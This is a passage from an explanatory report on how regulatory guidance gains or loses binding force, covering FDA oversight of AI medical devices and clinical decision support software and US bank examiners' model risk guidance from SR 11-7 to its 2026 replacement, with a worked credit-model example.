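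Some of the advice also rests on binding law. The FDA recommends a plan for monitoring the device after sale, because a change in patients or scanners can make a model less accurate without anyone noticing. In a 510(k), the agency generally requires such a plan only if a special control for that type of device calls for one. In De Novo review it can create that special control, as it did for the sepsis software, and in premarket approval it can make monitoring a condition of approval. The draft also cites existing regulations that require makers to control design changes, investigate faults and report deaths and serious injuries.

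The guidance is still a draft. In fiscal 2026 the FDA put finishing it on the "B-list" of documents it would publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved it to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. RAPS reports that the agency's stated aim is to finalise, withdraw or reissue drafts within five years of the close of comments. Comments on this draft were due by 7 April 2025, so the FDA could leave it unfinished until 2030 and still meet that goal.

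### Ten principles become study designs

Some of the draft's content goes back to an even less formal document. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice on a few pages. In substance, they ask developers to:

1. Use experts from several disciplines throughout the product's life.
2. Follow good software engineering and security practice.
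3. Collect data that represent the intended patients.
4. Keep training data and test data independent.
5. Base the reference answers on the best available methods.
6. Fit the model's design to the data and to the intended use.
7. Focus on how well people and the AI perform together.
8. Test under clinically relevant conditions.
9. Give users clear and essential information.
10. Monitor the model in use and manage the risks of retraining.

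Few developers would object to any of these principles. They contained no thresholds or test methods, and the three regulators presented them as a basis for future work rather than as requirements.

The FDA's draft quotes the seventh principle, then explains that for some devices a test of the model alone may not be enough. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the agency expects the main evidence to come from a reader study, which compares doctors working with and without the software. A reader study needs doctors, cases and a statistical plan, so it can cost far more than running a model on stored scans. The draft also makes the fourth principle more concrete. The FDA now recommends hiding the test data from the model's developers, and Lenz reads the draft as calling for test data from different sites than the training data.

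The FDA was already asking for reader studies of older image-analysis software long before 2021. The principle gave the agency an internationally agreed reason to apply this existing method to AI in general.

The principles also spread to other countries. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), the group whose risk grid the FDA borrowed in 2019, published its own version, also with ten principles. The forum cannot bind anyone, but its members include the regulators of most large device markets, and each can write the principles into its own guidance or reviews. A company that sells in several countries may then face the same expectation from each regulator, so it would gain little by persuading only one of them to drop it.

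### How technical standards gain force

Medical software companies also work to consensus standards. IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how to plan, write, test and maintain medical software. It requires more documentation where a software failure could cause more serious harm. ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. The maker identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, reduces the risk, and keeps checking its estimates after sale.

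Since 1997 the FDA has had statutory power to recognise technical standards. A maker may submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that it has met a recognised standard, in place of some of the evidence it would otherwise send. For example, under the FDA's 2023 guidance on software submissions, a maker can declare conformity to IEC 62304 instead of describing its development practices. It must identify the edition of the standard and disclose any deviations.

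Using a standard that the FDA recognises is voluntary, but it is less work than the alternative, because a company with its own development method has to describe the method and convince a reviewer that it works. A reviewer may also cite a recognised standard in a deficiency letter. Once a company declares that it conforms to a standard, it has to follow it, because submitting a false declaration violates the Act.

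ISO 13485 has gone further and become part of a federal regulation. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a maker controls design, suppliers, production, complaints and corrections. In February 2024, after notice and comment, the FDA issued a final rule that replaced most of its own quality system regulation with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, incorporated by reference. The rule took effect on 2 February 2026. A US manufacturer that breaks a requirement of the standard now generally breaks federal regulation as well.

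The rule changed practice less than it changed the law. The FDA judged ISO 13485's requirements "substantially similar" to the ones they replaced. Many exporters already held certificates for the standard because foreign regulators expected them, so the rule mostly removed a duplicate set of procedures.

Incorporation also ties American law to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, even if ISO publishes a new one, until the FDA makes another rule. The agency can recognise a new edition of IEC 62304 or ISO 14971 with far less procedure. ISO 13485 refers readers to ISO 14971 for further information on risk management, but that reference does not make ISO 14971 law. A company can safely conclude only that inspectors will be familiar with the standard's methods.

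### Cybersecurity advice became a statutory duty

The FDA issued guidance on cybersecurity in device submissions in 2014 and proposed longer versions in 2018 and 2022. In the later drafts it recommended a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and other components in a device. When researchers discover a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital can use the list to quickly identify which of its devices contain that component.

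While this was only guidance, a company could propose another way to show that its device was secure. The FDA asked Congress for clearer authority. In December 2022, in the same spending law that authorised change control plans, Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

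The maker of such a device must submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, provide updates and patches, and supply a software bill of materials. These duties took effect in March 2023, but the FDA said that until October 2023 it would generally not refuse a submission solely because it lacked cybersecurity information.

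A company can no longer offer a substitute for the bill of materials, and the FDA cannot drop the requirement by revising its guidance. But Congress did not define "reasonable assurance". In September 2023, the FDA issued guidance on the evidence it would look for, including threat models and security testing. The statute specified which documents a maker must provide but left much of their content to guidance, as section 515C did for change control plans.

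### Clinical decision support guidance and the limits of the statute

With clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient, critics accused the FDA of using guidance to take back what Congress had given away. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

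- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
- It lets them review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

In final guidance of September 2022, the FDA read the third condition narrowly. Software remained a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options, if it produced a risk score for a particular condition, or if it supported a time-critical decision. The agency worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer suggests. It thought this bias was more likely when software offered a single answer and the user had little time to question it.

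Critics answered that Congress had written "recommendations" without excluding software that gives only one, and that the Act didn't mention risk scores or urgency. They also complained that the final guidance differed so sharply from the 2019 draft that companies had no chance to comment on some of its most important limits. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance.

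The safety concern was reasonable, but the critics had a good textual argument. Congress had already addressed over-reliance in the fourth condition, which requires that professionals be able to check the software's reasoning. The FDA could have argued under that condition that nobody can check the reasoning in an emergency. The wording of the third condition gives less support for a ban on single recommendations.

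The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Scott and colleagues say the new policy relaxes oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review themselves.

This is enforcement discretion. The FDA does not plan to enforce the Act against such software, but it does not concede that the software falls outside the Act. The FDA used one non-binding document to restore freedom that companies had lost through another, and future FDA leadership could reverse the policy again. Patients and hospitals that preferred the stricter reading have no statutory guarantee either.

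The procedure for such changes has also drawn criticism. In *Regulatory must reads*, an article from a device testing company, Stowe (2026) noted that the FDA's device centre shifted in the first quarter of 2026 towards "Level II" guidance, which it can issue before taking comments. Stowe warned that uncertainty often follows when an agency bypasses public comment. That applies whether the guidance loosens requirements or tightens them.

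### Is this rulemaking by another name?

Critics say the FDA gets most of the effect of a regulation without the work or the lawsuits. Firms began adjusting to the January 2025 draft guidance before the agency had finished considering their comments.

The FDA replies with the usual disclaimer at the front of its guidance, which lets a firm use "an alternative approach" that satisfies the law. The agency's procedures give this disclaimer practical effect. Its instructions on deficiency letters tell applicants how to propose alternatives, the least burdensome provisions limit what reviewers may demand, and supervisors must check the letters before they go out. The draft guidance on AI devices also leaves the choice of study open in many places, because a test that suits a heart monitor would be of little use for a program that reads X-rays.

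The reply is much weaker for the decision support guidance. A company that disagrees about how to test a device can bring other evidence to the reviewer, but it has no alternative approach to offer if it disagrees about whether its product is a device at all. It can either enter a review that it believes Congress abolished or sell the product and risk enforcement. The case for full rulemaking is therefore stronger for a policy on who needs the agency's permission than for one on the contents of an application.

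Rulemaking can be slow too. The FDA proposed the ISO 13485 rule in February 2022, and it took effect four years later, even though the subject was familiar and the new requirements were close to the old ones. A regulation on how to validate AI models might be out of date before it took effect. Guidance can also be slow, and the FDA's AI guidance is still a draft, but reviewers and companies can use a draft while they wait for the final version.

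The published data do not show how often a firm can depart from FDA guidance and still get its device authorised. The FDA's audits check whether reviewers gave a basis for their requests, but they do not count how many applicants proposed an alternative, how many reviewers accepted one, or how many extra days it took. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because deficiency letters are normally confidential. The FDA could publish those numbers without naming any company, and doing so would test its claim that it welcomes alternatives far better than another disclaimer would.

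## How bank examiners made model risk guidance compulsory

Unlike a device maker, a bank can usually start using a new model without asking anyone. But federal examiners can later review the model, criticise how the bank manages it, and return to check what the bank did in response. These visits turned guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from decisions based on wrong or misused models) into a duty that few banks felt able to refuse.

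Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks.

### From model validation to model risk

The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to the heads of all national banks, explained how to check the computer models that banks used to score borrowers, value loans and measure trading risk. The OCC had seen banks rely on wrong prices or read too much into a model's results, and in many more cases banks had escaped large losses "only fortuitously". It recommended that banks have each model's logic independently reviewed, compare the model with others, and compare its predictions with what later happened. It also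 wanted banks to control changes to a model, because someone could hide a trading loss by slightly altering an assumption about interest rates.

The OCC left senior managers to weigh the costs and benefits of validation. But it warned that managing risk with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". Under federal law an agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, so the warning tied the OCC's advice to its enforcement powers without a rule.

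At a workshop in February 2006, an OCC official told bankers that the agency had responded to the growth of modelling "by examining for model validation processes", and that the bulletin contained its expectations. The OCC (2006) explained in the workshop papers that the stakes were rising because new international capital rules, known as Basel II, would let some banks use their own credit models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. An optimistic model could therefore leave a bank with too little capital.

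The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) replaced the bulletin that April. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter; the OCC's number for it is 2011-12. It went beyond validation to cover how banks build, use and govern their models. In the cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve wrote that the text was for banks and also for supervisors to use "as they assess organizations' management of model risk".

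The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017, and all three agencies replaced it in April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC said in *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) that it wanted consistent expectations across banks. It generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. But Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz wrote in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (2017) that the FDIC had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks "for some time", so those banks had to meet its expectations before the FDIC adopted it.

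### What the 2011 guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into numerical estimates. Every model has components that take in data and assumptions, process them, and report the results. The inputs can be expert opinions if the output is quantitative. A spreadsheet can therefore be a model, and so can a machine-learning program that estimates the chance of default. A chatbot that answers customers in words is harder to classify, though the agencies wanted rigorous controls on qualitative methods too.

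Model risk has two main sources. The model may contain errors, such as bad data, a wrong formula or a coding mistake. Or the bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying a mortgage model to credit cards or by continuing to use a model after customers' behaviour has changed.

The main safeguard is "effective challenge", which the agencies describe as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. The critics need a reason to look for faults, so their pay and careers should not depend on approving the model. They also need the technical knowledge to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

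Validation puts this into practice, and it has three core elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the theory, data, assumptions and choice of variables, and compare the model with alternatives. They may change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs jump.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks that the model still works as intended, that its data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. It compares results with other models and studies the cases in which staff overrode the model.
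- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares forecasts with actual results. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

Each bank should keep an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired, with each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. It should also ask vendors for evidence of how they built and tested their models, then validate its own use of them. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for managing model risk. It should establish a bank-wide framework, make sure model risk stays within the level it is willing to accept, and approve the policies and review them annually. It can delegate approval and will normally leave the daily work to senior managers.

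Most of these sentences use "should". Banks may adapt the details to their size, risks and use of models, but the guidance has no equivalent of the FDA's standard disclaimer. It also gives internal auditors the job of checking whether validators work "in accordance with this guidance". A bank that follows this advice has its own staff looking for departures from the guidance before any examiner arrives.

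### From a private criticism to a public order

Examiners read a bank's policies, model inventory and validation reports, often with help from the agency's quantitative specialists. If they find a serious weakness, they issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a criticism that they expect the bank to correct. The bank's managers and directors receive the MRA in confidence, so investors, customers and other banks do not normally see it.

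The most detailed public account of this process up to 2025 is a proposed rule from regulators who wanted to change it, the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025). It explains that OCC examiners wrote MRAs about "deficient practices", which included any practice that departed from sound risk management principles and could harm the bank's condition. The examiners did not have to show that serious financial harm was likely. The 2011 guidance set out the agencies' sound principles for models, so it was the obvious place for an examiner to look.

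After an MRA, events usually follow this order:

1. The bank writes an action plan that deals with the cause of the problem. It can propose the method and timetable, but the OCC makes the final decision on both.
2. Examiners verify that the bank has carried out the plan. They then wait for evidence that the correction works and will last before they close the MRA.
3. If the bank doesn't correct the problem, or the problem is serious enough, the agency may lower the bank's supervisory rating, which is also confidential.
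4. A poor rating can restrict the bank's growth.
5. The agency may seek an informal agreement or a formal, legally enforceable order.

The usual rating system, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A composite rating of 3 on its five-point scale is less than satisfactory and can limit a bank's ability to merge across state lines, open a first branch in another state or own certain kinds of subsidiary.

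The Federal Reserve rates the largest firms on a different scale. Under its *LISCC Supervisory Program Enforcement Actions Operating Manual* (2021), written for the staff who supervise these firms, a rating of "Deficient-1" for capital, liquidity, or governance and controls creates a strong presumption of an informal enforcement action, and "Deficient-2" creates a strong presumption of a formal one. A financial group that no longer counts as well managed must also either give up activities such as underwriting securities or sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve. Under the agreement, it can continue its existing business but needs prior approval to start new activities of this kind or buy companies engaged in them. The Federal Reserve generally keeps these agreements secret because publishing one would reveal the rating.

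A bank planning an acquisition therefore has a strong reason to settle an argument about validation reports, even if it thinks the examiner is wrong. Nicholas Parrillo's study of guidance found that firms weigh the chance that an agency will notice a departure. After an MRA, the agency is almost certain to notice, because its examiners have already written down the problem and will return to it. The OCC and FDIC acknowledge that a bank must in practice correct the problem whether or not its directors agree, and that failing to do so "often eventually results in an enforcement action".

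The last step, an order, needs a legal ground. An unsafe or unsound practice is one under the statute, but departing from guidance is not. The statute doesn't define the term "unsafe or unsound practice". Many courts have used a definition that John Horne, a federal official, gave Congress in 1966, which covers conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could cause abnormal risk or loss if it continued. Guidance can help an agency show what the accepted standards are, and the 2011 text describes many of its recommendations as already common industry practice.

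A bank that went to court over a missing validation report might still have a good case, since some judges require a fairly direct effect on the bank's financial soundness. But getting to court takes time, because a contested case at the Federal Reserve goes first to an administrative law judge and then to the Board of Governors, which also brought the charges. Most banks would rather consent to an order, and breaking one can lead to daily fines.

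### Orders that named the guidance

The clearest public example is the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013) against JPMorgan Chase, which followed the bank's large trading losses of 2012. The agency found failings that included inadequate controls over some of the bank's market risk and price risk models. JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had 90 days to submit a plan for managing these models, and the plan had to "ensure compliance" with OCC Bulletin 2011-12, among other things.

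For those models, JPMorgan now had an enforceable duty to follow a document that was still only guidance for everyone else. The order also added requirements that the guidance lacked. The bank had to list every unreviewed model and, where appropriate, hold extra capital against it until it was validated. It had to check at least once a year for models that did not meet the order's terms. Model reviewers needed explicit authority to challenge developers, which made effective challenge a legal obligation.

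Two other provisions required JPMorgan to plan for the full and timely correction of all MRAs, and to revise its plans whenever the applicable "supervisory guidelines" changed. Future guidance could therefore become legally binding on the bank without a new order.

The Federal Reserve (2013) issued a parallel order against JPMorgan's holding company on the same day. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quoted the order's finding that the group had deficiencies in its oversight of model validation.

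Models also appear in orders about money laundering, since banks use them to flag suspicious payments. The OCC (2024) listed "transaction monitoring and models" among one bank's unsafe or unsound practices and found that the bank had made too little progress on a problem the agency had already reported to it. In this field, a statute requires the agency to issue an order when a bank fails to correct certain reported problems. New York has also made some of the same expectations binding by regulation. The state's Part 504 requires testing and validation of these models, according to *BSA/AML and Sanctions Model Risk Management*, a guide from the consultancy Stout.

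Such orders prove that agencies could enforce the guidance, but they are a poor measure of how often examiners relied on it, because there would be no public record of a bank correcting its models after a private MRA.

### One credit model, from inventory to remediation

Suppose a national bank with $60 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The model combines several hundred decision trees, which sort applicants by income, debts and payment history. The lending department lists it in the bank's model inventory and notes that it may be used only for personal loans. One input is an income estimate from a vendor, so the bank asks for the vendor's test results and checks the estimates against its own customers' records.

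A separate team validates the model. Nobody can usefully read several hundred decision trees, so the team relies heavily on tests. It compares the model with the bank's old scorecard and changes applicants' incomes slightly to see whether the estimates change sensibly. It finds that the training data all come from years of low unemployment. The team approves the model on condition that the lending department compares forecasts with actual defaults and acts if they diverge.

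In the first year the bank makes 10,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 4 percent, or 400 defaults, but 520 borrowers default. If every loan had a 4 percent risk and defaults were independent, the 95 percent range would be 400 ± 1.96 × √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 362 to 438. Defaults tend to rise together in a weak economy, so the true range is wider, but a gap of this size still needs an explanation. At $6,000 lost per default, the 120 extra defaults cost the bank $720,000.

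The validators recommend limits on the model. The head of lending blames the economy and keeps using the model, and nobody overrules that decision. OCC examiners read the file and conclude that the validators were capable and independent but had no power to change anything, so their challenge was not effective. In an MRA, the examiners tell the bank to fix or limit the model and to give its model risk staff the authority to restrict models.

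The bank changes its policy within two months and rebuilds the model with newer data. It then runs both versions on the next 5,000 loans. The old model forecasts 200 defaults and the new one forecasts 255. The actual number is 262. By the same calculation, that is inside the new model's range of about 225 to 285 and outside the old model's range of 173 to 227, so the bank replaces the old model.

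But it takes a year to find out whether a one-year forecast was right. Examiners may accept earlier evidence, such as missed payments in the first few months, or they may keep the MRA open until the full results arrive. If they keep it open, a bank that wants to merge with a competitor during that year has to do so with an open criticism on its record.

### How practice went beyond the text

The 2011 guidance recommends reviewing each model at least once a year, but the review can simply confirm that earlier validation work is still good enough. The agencies also called it "generally good practice" to repeat full validation "at some fixed interval", but did not say how long the interval should be.

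Many banks read the two recommendations as one. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets), that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. It reported that even small, simple banks had been doing full annual validations. Some had set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's product became unavailable, although a footnote in the 2011 guidance said that smaller banks using vendor models might not need such staff.

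The OCC gave no figures for how common this was and did not say who started it. Examiners may have asked for annual validation, or consultants and cautious compliance officers may have recommended it. Either way, a bank had little reason to validate less often, because skipping an unnecessary validation saved money but could lead to an MRA if examiners thought it was needed. The OCC seems to have recognised this fear, because it promised not to criticise a community bank solely for the frequency or scope of validation the bank had reasonably chosen.

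The language used about the guidance also became stricter. The OCC told bankers in the closing slides of its 2006 workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, that validation was not a "pass-fail" test. The Arizona Banker (2016), a trade magazine, wrote that banks had built model risk groups but "model validations still failed examinations". Mark Levonian, who gave the OCC's closing remarks at the 2006 workshop, later joined the consultancy Promontory. In a 2017 article for banks newly covered by the FDIC's adoption of the guidance, he and his colleagues advised them to compare their practices with "the requirements of the guidance".

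The guidance also reached companies that were not banks, because a bank that must justify a purchased model needs the vendor's documents and test results. A financial technology (fintech) company that wants to sell a credit model to banks will find it easier to prepare that evidence once than to argue with every buyer. *Model Risk Management SR 11-7*, a guide from the compliance software company Signzy, describes the text as "not a formal rule" but a widely followed "de facto standard".

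Fintech lenders and insurers have also borrowed parts of the framework for their own models, though there is no good count of how many. They had practical reasons to do so even without an examiner, since the guidance offered ready-made job descriptions, inventories and tests that former bank employees already knew. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, lists *SR 11-7* as a reference in its AI governance framework. According to *What Is SR 11-7?*, an explainer from the software company MathWorks, regulators in other countries have published similar guidance.

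On 1 April 2026, RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates, told banks in its *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026) that the 2011 text "still governs how national bank examiners evaluate your AI". The agencies withdrew the 2011 text sixteen days later.

### The banks' complaint and the case for discretion

Banks complain that this system amounts to private regulation, written for one bank at a time. An agency would have to go through notice and comment to require annual validation by rule, but an examiner can get the same result from one bank with a confidential letter. The bank can't see what examiners have told its competitors, so it has trouble showing unfair treatment. The decisions also create no public precedent that another bank could cite.

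The agencies also kept their own instructions to staff secret. The Federal Reserve published the first of its staff manuals on supervising the largest banks only in December 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she had tried for years to make them public.

By 2025 the OCC and FDIC accepted much of the complaint. They wrote that their broad standard had caused "a proliferation of supervisory criticisms for immaterial procedural, documentation, or other deficiencies", and that MRAs often stayed open long after banks had fixed the problem. But the agencies' leaders were arguing for a narrower standard, and they didn't publish how many such criticisms there were or how many concerned models. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) provides independent evidence of delay. For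 most of the findings it examined from reviews that covered several large or foreign banks at once, supervisors took several months to finish checking the corrections that banks had submitted.

Supervisors answer that models vary too much for a detailed rule. A test that suits a trading model may be useless for a credit model, and a small bank with four purchased models doesn't need JPMorgan's procedures. In 2006 the Comptroller, John Dugan, said the final judgement about a bank's models belonged "in the hands of the examiners", after working with the agency's quantitative experts (OCC, 2006). Courts have given this view some support. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that Congress had left the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe practices to the regulators' expertise.

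Discretion also lets examiners act before a bank loses money. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. A bank also has the least financial evidence of a problem at such times, so an examiner who must wait until losses are probable may act too late. This is a better reason for early criticism than for secrecy, since an agency could publish typical findings without naming the banks.

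Paperwork is also hard to separate from financial risk in the way the banks' complaint suggests. The $720,000 loss in the example is trivial for a bank with $60 billion in assets, so a critic could reasonably call the MRA a quarrel about internal procedure. A supervisor could reply that if a head of lending can ignore the validators on a small loan model, other managers can probably ignore them on the models that determine the bank's capital.

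## How regulators withdrew the force of the bank guidance

Between 2018 and 2026 the federal banking agencies withdrew much of the force that their examiners had given to guidance. Restricting the grounds on which an examiner can criticise a bank will probably change more than declaring that guidance was not law, which changed little. But two days after the restriction took effect, the OCC gave its examiners a new document about AI to work from.

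### A disclaimer becomes a rule

In September 2018 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and two other financial regulators issued a joint statement on the role of guidance. They wrote that guidance lacks the force of law, that they do not bring enforcement actions based on it, and that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" it. But the statement was itself only guidance, so a bank could not hold an agency to it. Two banking associations petitioned for a firmer commitment, and in 2021 the agencies adopted a fuller version of the statement as a rule.

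The 2021 rule explicitly covered MRAs, so an examiner could no longer issue one for "non-compliance" with guidance. Examiners could still mention guidance, even in writing, as an example of sound practice. The agencies also refused to limit MRAs to breaches of law, because they wanted examiners to raise problems early.

This left examiners an easy way around the rule. An examiner who found an unvalidated model in 2022 could not write that the bank had departed from the 2011 guidance. The examiner could still write that the bank managed its model risk poorly and point to the guidance to show what good management looked like, which would have left the bank with the same work to do.

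Small banks evidently still feared criticism after the rule, because in 2025 the OCC had to tell them that annual validation was not required. The rule may have had more effect at large banks with good lawyers.

### Which letters should have gone to Congress

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before the rule can take effect. Congress can then vote to disapprove it. The Federal Reserve had not submitted SR 11-7, its version of the 2011 guidance. In April 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Act.

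GAO concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Federal Reserve had argued that its letters were not binding, but GAO said this made no difference because Congress had wanted to see guidance documents as well as regulations. The Act exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect outsiders, but GAO thought SR 11-7 could lead banks to change how they ran their core business. It quoted the Federal Reserve's advice that "all banks should ensure" that their policies were consistent with the guidance.

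GAO decided the same day that two other Federal Reserve letters, SR 12-17 and SR 14-8, were rules and that SR 15-7 was not. In 2020 it decided that SR 15-18, on capital planning, was also a rule. GAO found that SR 23-8, which describes a procedure for getting the Federal Reserve's non-objection, did not have to go to Congress.

A "rule" in this sense is only a document that Congress may review. GAO called SR 11-7 non-binding and had no power to cancel it, and the letter stayed in place for another six and a half years. But the opinion gave critics a procedural objection to add to their complaints about cost. House Republicans urged regulators to rescind four guidance documents, including the one on model risk, and called them "improperly issued" under the Act, according to FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents*.

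### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and 2026-13 by the OCC.

The agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce estimates from data. They now exclude simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules without using such theories. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, and it also covered mathematical theories. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

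In 2011 the agencies told banks what they "should" do, but now they mostly describe what "sound practice involves". They no longer recommend reviewing every model at least once a year, and they do not mention the board of directors. If the business need is urgent, a bank can use a model before validating it, as long as it pays closer attention to the model's limits. Internal auditors check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether it follows its own policies, but no longer whether validators follow the guidance.

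The agencies kept much of the technical advice, including effective challenge, the three elements of validation and the testing of vendors' models. A bank that was happy with its old procedures could keep nearly all of them. But the agencies now state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

That promise added little to the 2021 rule, which the agencies cite in a footnote to the promise. In the same footnote, they warn that they may still act against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". So in April an examiner could still get around the promise by criticising the bank's risk management without mentioning the guidance.

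The OCC also withdrew several related documents, including its handbook booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Withdrawing the booklet may have had the most practical effect, because examiners had used it to interpret the 2011 guidance.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions such as making a payment. The agencies described both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, including the personal loan model in the previous section, which combines several hundred decision trees at a bank with $60 billion in assets. It doesn't cover an AI agent that reads loan applications, asks for missing documents and approves small loans, although such an agent could lose the bank just as much money. The word "should" appears only once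 in the new text, in the footnote on this exclusion, where the agencies write that a bank's own risk management "should guide" its controls for tools that the guidance leaves out.

The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", but gave no date. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued this request for information, and press coverage of the OCC's AI framework in November did not mention one.

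### When an examiner may issue an MRA

The OCC and FDIC went further on 27 August 2026, when they finished the rule they had proposed the previous October. It took effect on 2 November. As the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains, an examiner may now issue an MRA only in one of these situations:

- The bank's conduct is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and, if it continued, "could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions", do material harm to the bank's financial condition. A material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when a bank fails, also counts.
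- The conduct is contrary to those standards and has already done material harm to the bank's financial condition.
- The conduct is "an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation".

An examiner can consider one act alone or several together. Harm to financial condition means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The list includes every component of the CAMELS rating except management, which is the component that model governance fits best.

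The agencies also defined the "unsafe or unsound practice" that can justify a formal order. The definition resembles the MRA test, but it sets a higher bar for future harm, which must be "likely", and a breach of law is a separate ground for an order. A bank must still correct the problem in an MRA, but failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so it cannot alone justify an order on that ground.

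An examiner who sees a lesser weakness can make a "supervisory observation". The bank's managers decide whether to act on it, and the agencies do not expect them to take it to the board. The agencies have also promised not to treat an observation like an MRA.

The bank in the previous section would probably have received an observation under this rule. Its head of lending imprudently ignored the validators, and the bank lost $720,000 on personal loans, but that was about 0.001 percent of its assets. To justify an MRA, an examiner would need to show that the same behaviour threatened something larger.

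Suppose the bank also overruled its validators on a $20 billion mortgage portfolio, and defaults there ran 1.2 percentage points above the forecast, as they did on the personal loans. The extra defaults would total $240 million. If the bank lost 40 cents on each dollar of those loans, it would lose $96 million, or 1.6 percent of $6 billion in capital. An examiner might call that material, but the bank could disagree, because the agencies refused to set a threshold.

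The bank would also be more likely to win such an argument than before. Examiners must now give the bank the basis for an MRA, using "objective facts and sound reasoning". The FDIC issued new guidelines for appeals in January 2026, and the OCC proposed changes to its own appeals process in February. In the formula from Parrillo's study, the new rule lowers both the chance that the agency acts and the chance that the bank loses.

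### The objections and the agencies' replies

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal and answered them in the Federal Register (2026). Many commenters supported the change, and one repeated the complaint about private regulation through MRAs. The agencies generally agreed with the supporters.

Opponents thought examiners would have to wait too long. Some argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the claim did not match supervisory experience. This reply is weak because the evidence is in the agencies' confidential examination records, which the commenters cannot see.

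The agencies gave a better answer on Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. They wrote that throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise in rates "reasonably foreseeable" and could have issued an MRA over a bank's vulnerability to it. That is plausible for 2022, when rates were already rising, but the same argument is less convincing for 2021, when the bank was still buying long-term bonds and few forecasters expected rates to rise so far.

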